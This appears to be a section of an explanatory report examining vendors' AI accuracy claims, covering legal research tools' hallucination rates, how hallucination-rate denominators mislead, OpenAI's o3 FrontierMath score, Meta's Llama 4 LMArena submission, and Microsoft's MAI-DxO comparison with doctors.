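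Many of the errors would be hard to notice without reading the cited case. For several rulings, Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the court had decided. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Poor searches contributed to 47 per cent of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI. The most common cause of hallucinations by Westlaw's tool, contributing to 61 per cent of them, was faulty reasoning about documents that often seemed relevant.

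All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers ran without access to any documents, so retrieval seems to help. But the researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to answer some questions it would otherwise have avoided. The comparison may therefore slightly overstate the legal products' advantage.

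### The dispute over products and definitions

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, its main Westlaw tool, three times. The company sold the tool to law firms but did not generally offer it to universities. The first version of the study therefore covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guidance by the company's own lawyers instead of cases and statutes. This left the study open to the objection that it had tested the wrong product. Magesh and colleagues accept that the narrow collection explains the many incomplete answers, but they point out that Thomson Reuters markets Ask Practical Law AI for general legal research, as "trusted, up-to-date legal know-how across all major practice areas".

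After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, its main tool. They ran the same questions on it in late May 2024 and added the results to a new version of the paper dated 3 June. The results partly supported the company's objection. The tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. The first version had therefore made Thomson Reuters look too good on hallucinations. The study did not test CoCounsel, so it does not directly refute Casetext's claim, the most sweeping of the three.

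The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis limited its claim to linked citations. When it released a second version of its tool in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but that every linked citation would be hallucination-free.

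On that reading, a citation passes if the link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool would also pass if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer. Their definition is closer to what a lawyer needs, because a real case that does not support the argument can do as much damage in court as an invented one. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is also strict. An answer that relies on an overruled case counts as a hallucination even if it gives a lawyer a useful place to start.

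Even under the narrow definitions, the claims are not fully accurate. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The researchers also cite a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI referred to cases decided in 2025. Still, most of the published examples involve real documents that the software misread or misapplied, so the LexisNexis promise is better described as misleading than false. A buyer who read "100% hallucination-free" would probably not guess that the promise covered the links but not the sentences around them.

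The researchers deliberately chose hard questions because, they argued, lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled. They say that 17 and 33 per cent are not estimates of how often the products fail in everyday use, and that only the vendors know what customers ask. This limits the study, although the products also hallucinated on bar exam questions and simple facts. A vendor that thinks the rates are too high for ordinary work could publish results for a random sample of its customers' questions, with confidential details removed.

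Grading was a smaller source of uncertainty. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, re-graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 41 of them (85.4 per cent). That is good agreement for legal work, and this much disagreement could not reduce a rate of 17 per cent to zero. It would matter far more for a rate of less than 1 in 100,000, such as Pieces claimed.

### Newer tests and different denominators

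The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its scores describe software from the spring of 2024. The researchers noticed the products' answers changing during the test, and LexisNexis had already replaced the version they tested by the time the June paper came out. The scores help assess what the companies claimed at the time, but they are a poor guide to what a law firm would buy today.

Language models that can look things up have improved since then. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four of its older models on real ChatGPT conversations with web search enabled. GPT-4o made at least one major false claim in 20.6 per cent of responses, and the later GPT-5-thinking in 4.8 per cent. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover general conversations, so they cannot show how much legal products have improved.

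The same chart also gives the share of individual claims that were wrong, and the improvement is smaller by that measure. OpenAI's o3 model got 12.7 per cent of its claims wrong, and 22.0 per cent of its responses contained a major error. The figures for GPT-5-thinking were 4.5 and 4.8 per cent. A marketing department could truthfully say that GPT-5-thinking hallucinated 65 per cent less than o3 by counting claims, or 78 per cent less by counting responses.

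Newer legal tests also penalize invention more strictly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes one that the testing company built with Harvey, which sells legal AI. AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks from 24 areas of practice, and three judges grade each piece of work. Work that contains a "material" hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. As with "severe", someone has to decide what counts as material. The tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

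Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" for general-purpose models, which is easy to misread. It comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, originally with 6,000 factual questions in six fields, one of them law. The rate is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent. A model that always replies "I don't know" has a rate of zero, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives such a model as an example of one that makes no errors.

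The measure is useful because it isolates what a model does when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. This means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, not 59 per cent of all questions, and left the rest unanswered. If it answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, for example, it would get 236 of the other 400 wrong and give no answer to 164. That makes 24 per cent of all questions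 answered wrongly, and 28 per cent of those it attempted. If it answered 700 correctly, the same hallucination rate would mean wrong answers to only 18 per cent of all questions.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers wrongly, as two other models show. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test's October 2026 version, at 68 per cent. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Fable's was 46. It therefore answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which imply that it got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong. Gemini gave fewer right answers than Fable but was much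 less likely to mislead someone who could not check them.

Journalists have confused the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", but reports 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate for an earlier Gemini model. These cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142 per cent. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On that basis, it answered about 40 per cent of all questions wrongly, which fits the net score of 13 in the same article.

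A company can use the same phrase for its own test and get a very different number. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, while OpenAI's launch announcement that month gave 4.2 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because they come from different tests. Both tests showed a large improvement on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 92 per cent on Artificial Analysis's test and 12.2 per cent on OpenAI's.

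Outsiders can look up the formula behind the 51 per cent, but they know much less about the 4.2 per cent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the figure to 2 per cent within hours of publishing it, then changed it back. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary "within a few percentage points" depending on the exact model version and test run. That variation could be as large as the 4.2 per cent itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on the model does not even give the number of test items. With 500 items, the true rate could be between about 2.4 and 6 per cent because of chance alone, while with 5,000 the range would be about 3.6 to 4.8 per cent.

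## Test scores at model launches: OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

When an AI company launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its competitors. The company runs many of these tests itself and chooses the conditions. In two well-known cases, the version that earned the advertised score differed from the one customers received. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, but the released o3 solved only about 10 per cent in an independent test. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second in a popular ranking of chat models, but the version that people could download ranked 32nd.

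### The choices behind a launch score

A company can report only the benchmarks that suit its model. It also writes the model's instructions, which can move a score by several points, as in the email software example. It decides whether the model may use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The software that connects a model to its tools and collects its answers is called a scaffold.

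On hard problems, the number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 10 per cent. If it has ten attempts and the company counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the score rises to about 65 per cent (1 minus 0.9 to the power 10). A programmer who can check each attempt automatically could benefit from all ten, unlike a customer who cannot tell which answers are right.

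Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, pooled 127 runs by various models to measure how many problems repeated attempts could solve. At least one run solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 per cent, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The best score on the benchmark at the end of 2025 was lower, at 40.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

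A model's score also depends on the computing budget. Reasoning models such as o3 write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more of them. Each step costs money, so a company may spend far more on a test question than on a customer's. The company also chooses which version of the model to test, and it may still be changing the model when it announces the score.

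Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the conditions of its own tests in detail, including the exact instructions. The model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. With these details, another laboratory could repeat the test on the public problems and compare results. Launch tables rarely have room for this much detail, though companies put some of it in a technical document called a system card.

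### Why o3 scored 25 per cent and then 10

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, presented the o3 result in December 2024. He said the company could score over 25 per cent with aggressive use of computing power, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story. The best previous score was 2 per cent. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025.

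| | OpenAI's test | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the result | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Version of o3 | Pre-release | Released |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Computing power | High | Probably lower |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's test. Epoch could therefore only suggest reasons for the gap: a more powerful scaffold, more computing power and a different set of problems.

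Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, OpenAI's score of 25 per cent on 180 problems has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and Epoch's score of 10 per cent on 290 problems has a margin of about 3.5. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points between two tests of these sizes.

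The change of problems could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the later set kept all 180 and o3 solved none of the 110 new ones, those 45 would still give it a score of 15.5 per cent. Epoch's result corresponds to about 29 solved problems.

The released model was also different. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, confirmed that the public version was a different model from the one it had tried before the release.

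Computing power is probably the largest cause of the gap. In December, OpenAI also published a lower-bound score for o3, which BusinessGhana notes matches Epoch's result. The pre-release model therefore seems to have scored about 10 per cent with less computing power, even before OpenAI changed the model and Epoch changed the problems. Outsiders cannot measure each cause separately because they cannot run the December version.

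Chen's statement may well have been accurate, and Chen did mention the heavy use of computing power. The 25 per cent figure became misleading when people repeated it as the score of the product that OpenAI later sold. The gap soon mattered less to customers, because newer OpenAI models were already outperforming o3 by the time Epoch published, as Crouse (2025) observes in *OpenAI's o3*.

### OpenAI's access to the benchmark

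OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising and for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

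In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Outsiders could not verify this. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on the 50 reserved problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

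The low score in April 2025 is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290 problems in Epoch's test, and a model trained on those solutions should have scored far above 10 per cent. This applies only to the released version, and access could have helped in subtler ways, such as showing OpenAI's engineers which kinds of problem to train the model on.

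Ownership also did not prevent errors in the benchmark. When the benchmark launched, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained a mistake. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42 per cent of the total.

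A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Such errors probably lowered both of o3's scores, so they do little to explain the gap between them. But they make it hard to compare scores from before and after June 2026. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94 per cent by September. Some of the rise from 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025 may come from the corrections, but most of it must be real progress. Even if no model could have got credit for any flawed problem, one that solved 94 per cent of the sound problems would still have scored about 55 per cent on the old version.

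### Llama 4's place on LMArena

LMArena, since renamed Arena, is a website where visitors compare chat models. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site could rank models by their share of wins, but a model that met only weak opponents would then look too strong. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the site's scale, if one model's score is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

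1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent. Two models can be many places apart in the rankings even when their scores differ by too little for most users to notice.

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Meta credits Maverick with an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is a chess rating system, and people often use the name for LMArena's scores.) Meta disclosed that the score came from an experimental version but, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, did not say that the freely available model might score differently.

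Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. This suggests that presentation explains some of its success, though fifth was still a strong result. Arena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The difference in quality may have been smaller than the fall in rank suggests, because many of the models in between had similar scores.

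In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users had noticed uneven quality because some services had not finished setting up the new models. Unfinished setup could explain poor results elsewhere in the first few days, but not why Meta had submitted a different model to Arena.

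Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Neither account gives the number of points this added.

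### Reporting the best of many versions

Meta had tested many models on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from 2 million comparisons and found 27 private Meta models on the main site in March 2025, plus another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private models on the main site between January and March. Companies could see the private scores and did not have to publish them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and the paper discloses that some of them had submitted models to Arena.

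When a company tests several models and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, even if the models are identical. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose a company submits several copies of one model whose true score is 1,300. After about 1,200 votes each, chance typically moves a copy's measured score about 10 points up or down, so the highest score will probably be above 1,300.

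| Identical copies tested | Average score of the best copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |
| 50 | 1,322 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

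In a reply to the paper, Arena said the difference between the identical copies' scores was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but the researchers argued that a company can benefit from such noise by discarding the lower score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the detailed account. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The method used for the table gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable if the gain comes from chance alone.

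The larger figures partly reflect real differences in quality, because some versions in the simulation were better than others. The gain depended on how much they varied. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily, and added that helping companies find their best model "is a good thing". That defence is fair when the company releases the winning version and its customers want the same things as Arena's voters, but it does not apply to Meta, which advertised one version and released another. Outsiders cannot tell how much selection contributed to the score of 1,417 because the scores of the 27 private models are not public.

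Singh and colleagues also disputed who had access to private testing. They described it as an unstated policy that benefited a few companies, and found no private models from universities. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. This weakens the charge of favouritism, although a small laboratory may not have nine models to test. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address the selection of scores. Arena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released, but a company could still release whichever model happened to score highest.

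Companies can also train on the questions that visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and compared its answers with another model's on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in Arena's style. The trained model's win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mix. It improved little on other tasks, which shows that practice on one kind of question can raise a score without making a model much better in general. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how human voters would respond.

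Arena has since tightened its rules. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, as Meta's did, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

The rules on private testing changed less. Companies may still test several versions and keep the results private, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena instead marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. If chance added 15 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 9 points on average,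 assuming Arena counts all the votes together. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the excess.

### What independent retests find

Meta claimed that Llama 4 Maverick's results were comparable to those of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, with less than half as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses to produce each token). Independent testing supported this claim fairly well. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis gave Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters, 49 points on its combined index and DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion, 53 points. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the released version of Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's own index at the time.

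Meta also advertised that Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, could handle more than 10 million tokens at once, but a model that can accept a very long document may still understand little of it. Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow the plot of long texts. On texts of 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28.1 per cent for Maverick and 90.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

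Independent testers can also make mistakes that hurt the vendor. Artificial Analysis first gave Scout 36 points, but its software had rejected some correct answers because the model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After Artificial Analysis changed the scoring rule, Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50. Scout's seven-point gain was larger than the original gap between Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

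For newer models, outside tests often confirm vendors' claims that a model has improved, even when the exact scores differ, as with GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rates. Launch tables can also include unfavourable results. When Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, its table listed the model at 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, behind three competitors at 92.7 to 94.3 per cent. Kahn noted that independent experts had yet to confirm Meta's results.

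Epoch avoids many of the problems of launch tables by testing competing models under the same conditions. On the corrected FrontierMath, it found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87 per cent of the main problems and 88 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest group. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75 per cent of Tier 4. The large rise in scores since o3 therefore does not depend on vendors' own tests.

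Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so the model that scored 88 per cent solved 36 and the one that scored 75 per cent solved about 31. With so few problems, a lead of five could be partly luck.

### Test questions in the training data

A retest cannot correct a score if the answers were in the model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many older benchmarks are available with their solutions. The model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen unintentionally, because developers may not notice a few thousand test questions among billions of pages.

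Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* cites a study that found more than half of the test items from several key benchmarks in the training data of Llama 1, Meta's 2023 model. One of these benchmarks was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that companies long included in their launch tables. This overlap does not show how much higher Llama 1 scored as a result, since models do not memorise everything in their training data. But a high score on such a test is weaker evidence of ability than the same score on new questions.

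Keeping questions private helps, but a tester usually has to send them to the vendor's computers to get the model's answers, so the vendor could store the questions and write its own solutions. Epoch has gone further with a set of mathematics problems that nobody had solved when it chose them, so no solution could have been in the training data. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that each model gets four attempts per problem, with web search and other tools. A mathematician confirms any solution before Epoch adds it to the main results.

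The Forecasting Research Institute tests models on questions about future events so that they cannot have memorised the answers. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that each round of the ForecastBench test includes 250 questions that software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. The testers have to wait for the events before they can score the forecasts, so a company cannot use this method to get a score in time for a model's launch.

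## Microsoft's diagnosis system and the choice of doctors to compare it with

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) could correctly diagnose up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while experienced doctors managed 20 per cent. In October 2026 the journal Science published a later version of the study, in which the system scored 83 per cent and the doctors 36 per cent. The doctors did better than before mainly because they could look things up.

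### How a simulated case works

The New England Journal of Medicine publishes case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and many of the cases took several specialists to solve. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Microsoft team, turned 304 of them into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and at each turn can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

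A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full record and releases a finding only when the player asks. If the player orders a test that isn't in the record, it makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

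One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the estimated cost was $795.

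MAI-DxO instructs an existing language model to play a panel of five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to needless expense and check the panel's work.

Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the main disease is right and treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians re-graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, usually because they thought it too strict. Grading errors this rare cannot explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

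### The doctors in the first study

Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper as the AI systems and attempted an average of 36 cases each. They got 19.9 per cent right on average, and the best doctor got 41 per cent.

The study barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online sources. They also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, according to the announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025). Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban searches, because the original cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer. But the ban affected only the doctors, because a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, probably including much of what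 a doctor would look up, and can use that knowledge during the test.

King and Nori defended the conditions as "a fair comparison to raw human performance" but acknowledged that doctors may use all of these aids in normal practice. The doctors in the study averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

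King and Nori wrote that the doctors had worked on "the same tasks" as the system, but the system's 85.5 per cent covers all 304 cases, and the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. The system performed about as well on those 56, so using all 304 did not make it look better. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

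The announcement also combined results from different versions of the system. The 85.5 per cent came from a setting in which several panels work in parallel and another picks the best answer. Tests and visits in that setting cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper setting cost about $2,400 per case but scored 79.9 per cent. Microsoft said that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than physicians, which is true of the cheaper setting but not of the one that produced the advertised 85 per cent.

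### From the announcement to the journal

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the new results on the day the Science paper came out. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, by the Korean journalist Park (2026), gives the doctors' scores with and without reference materials, so readers can compare the two versions closely.

| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
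| Hard cases | 304 | 304 |
| Language model | OpenAI's o3 | Probably OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| MAI-DxO on hard cases | 85.5% (best setting) | 83% |
| Generalists without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Generalists with references | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO on emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Doctors on emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |

The language model changed between the two versions. The Ukrainian journalist Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 per cent on the hard cases and that MAI-DxO added about four points, bringing the score to the published 83 per cent. The closest equivalent in the first study, a single panel running on o3 with no budget limit, scored 81.9 per cent, so on that comparison the system improved slightly. Neither Park nor Syzov mentions a change in the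 scoring rule.

The system was right 4.3 times as often as the doctors in 2025, and 2.3 times as often as doctors with references in 2026. Nearly all of that drop comes from the doctors' higher score, since the ratio would have fallen to 2.4 if only their score had changed and to 4.2 if only the system's had. Most of the doctors' gain seems to come from the textbooks and web searches that Park says they could use, because doctors without them scored only two points more than doctors did in 2025. If any doctors found the original case online, the 36 per cent score for doctors with references would be too high and the system's real advantage would be larger.

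A ratio also exaggerates the change, because when the score in the denominator is low, a small change in it moves the ratio a lot. The system made 82 per cent fewer wrong diagnoses than the doctors in 2025. In the fairer 2026 test, it made 73 per cent fewer than doctors with references, which is still a large advantage.

News headlines often left out the conditions. *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times* (Mikhail, 2025) compared the system simply with "doctors". After the Science paper, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which matches the comparison with doctors who had references. But *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) still used the older ratio, which fits only the comparison with doctors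 who had no references (83 divided by 22 is 3.8). Park's subheading applies a ratio of 3.7 to both rare diseases and emergencies, although the article's emergency figures give 1.7.

The claim that software is "better than a doctor" depends on two measurements, one of the software and one of the doctors. A seller can double the advantage without improving the product by testing the doctors under worse conditions. To judge the claim, a hospital needs to know which doctors took part, what they could consult, how long they had and whether they saw the same cases as the software. Results from other studies vary with these conditions. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency cases, against 55 per cent for physicians.

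### How much MAI-DxO adds to the language model

For a hospital choosing software, comparing MAI-DxO with the language model alone is as important as comparing it with doctors. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6 per cent on its own and 81.9 per cent with a single MAI-DxO panel. That gain was not statistically significant, although the gain from running several panels in parallel was. Most of the advantage over doctors therefore came from o3.

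The later results are similar, but the benefit varies greatly between models. Syzov reports that on the hard cases MAI-DxO raised GPT-5.5's score from 72 to almost 87 per cent, and that of Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4 to almost 69. Microsoft could have put the 87 per cent in its headline, but this time it advertised a lower score.

MAI-DxO made little difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5 did about equally well with and without it, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent either way. Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson added that the system also helps to control costs. MAI-DxO did cut GPT-5's cost of about $8,400 per case by roughly $3,000 on the hard cases, but it saved little or nothing on the emergency cases.

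Syzov describes these sums as the cost of running the AI. In the 2025 study, the equivalent figures were the estimated prices of tests and doctors' visits, while running the model cost about 15 cents per case.

### Specialists and ordinary patients

Critics objected that generalists do not normally handle such cases alone. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were not specialists working together, and TechCrunch made the same point. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, which the doctors in the study could not do.

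Nori and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody could expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and asked whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The benchmark is a poor test of whether AI beats a hospital team, because its answer key is made up of diagnoses doctors had already reached. A new group of specialists who did not know the answers could still attempt the cases, and their score would be a much better guide for a large hospital.

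Microsoft's best defence for comparing its system with generalists is that many patients cannot easily see a specialist. Dominic King, who leads its health work, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in medical care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. For a rural clinic with one family doctor, the relevant comparison is with generalists who have their usual reference materials. The 36 per cent figure is therefore more useful to such a clinic than the original 20 per cent.

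Neither of Microsoft's headline comparisons includes doctors using AI. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) argues that people and AI working together do better than either alone. It also cites an analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy, level with non-expert doctors but well below experts. That analysis predates GPT-5, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the doctors' expertise.

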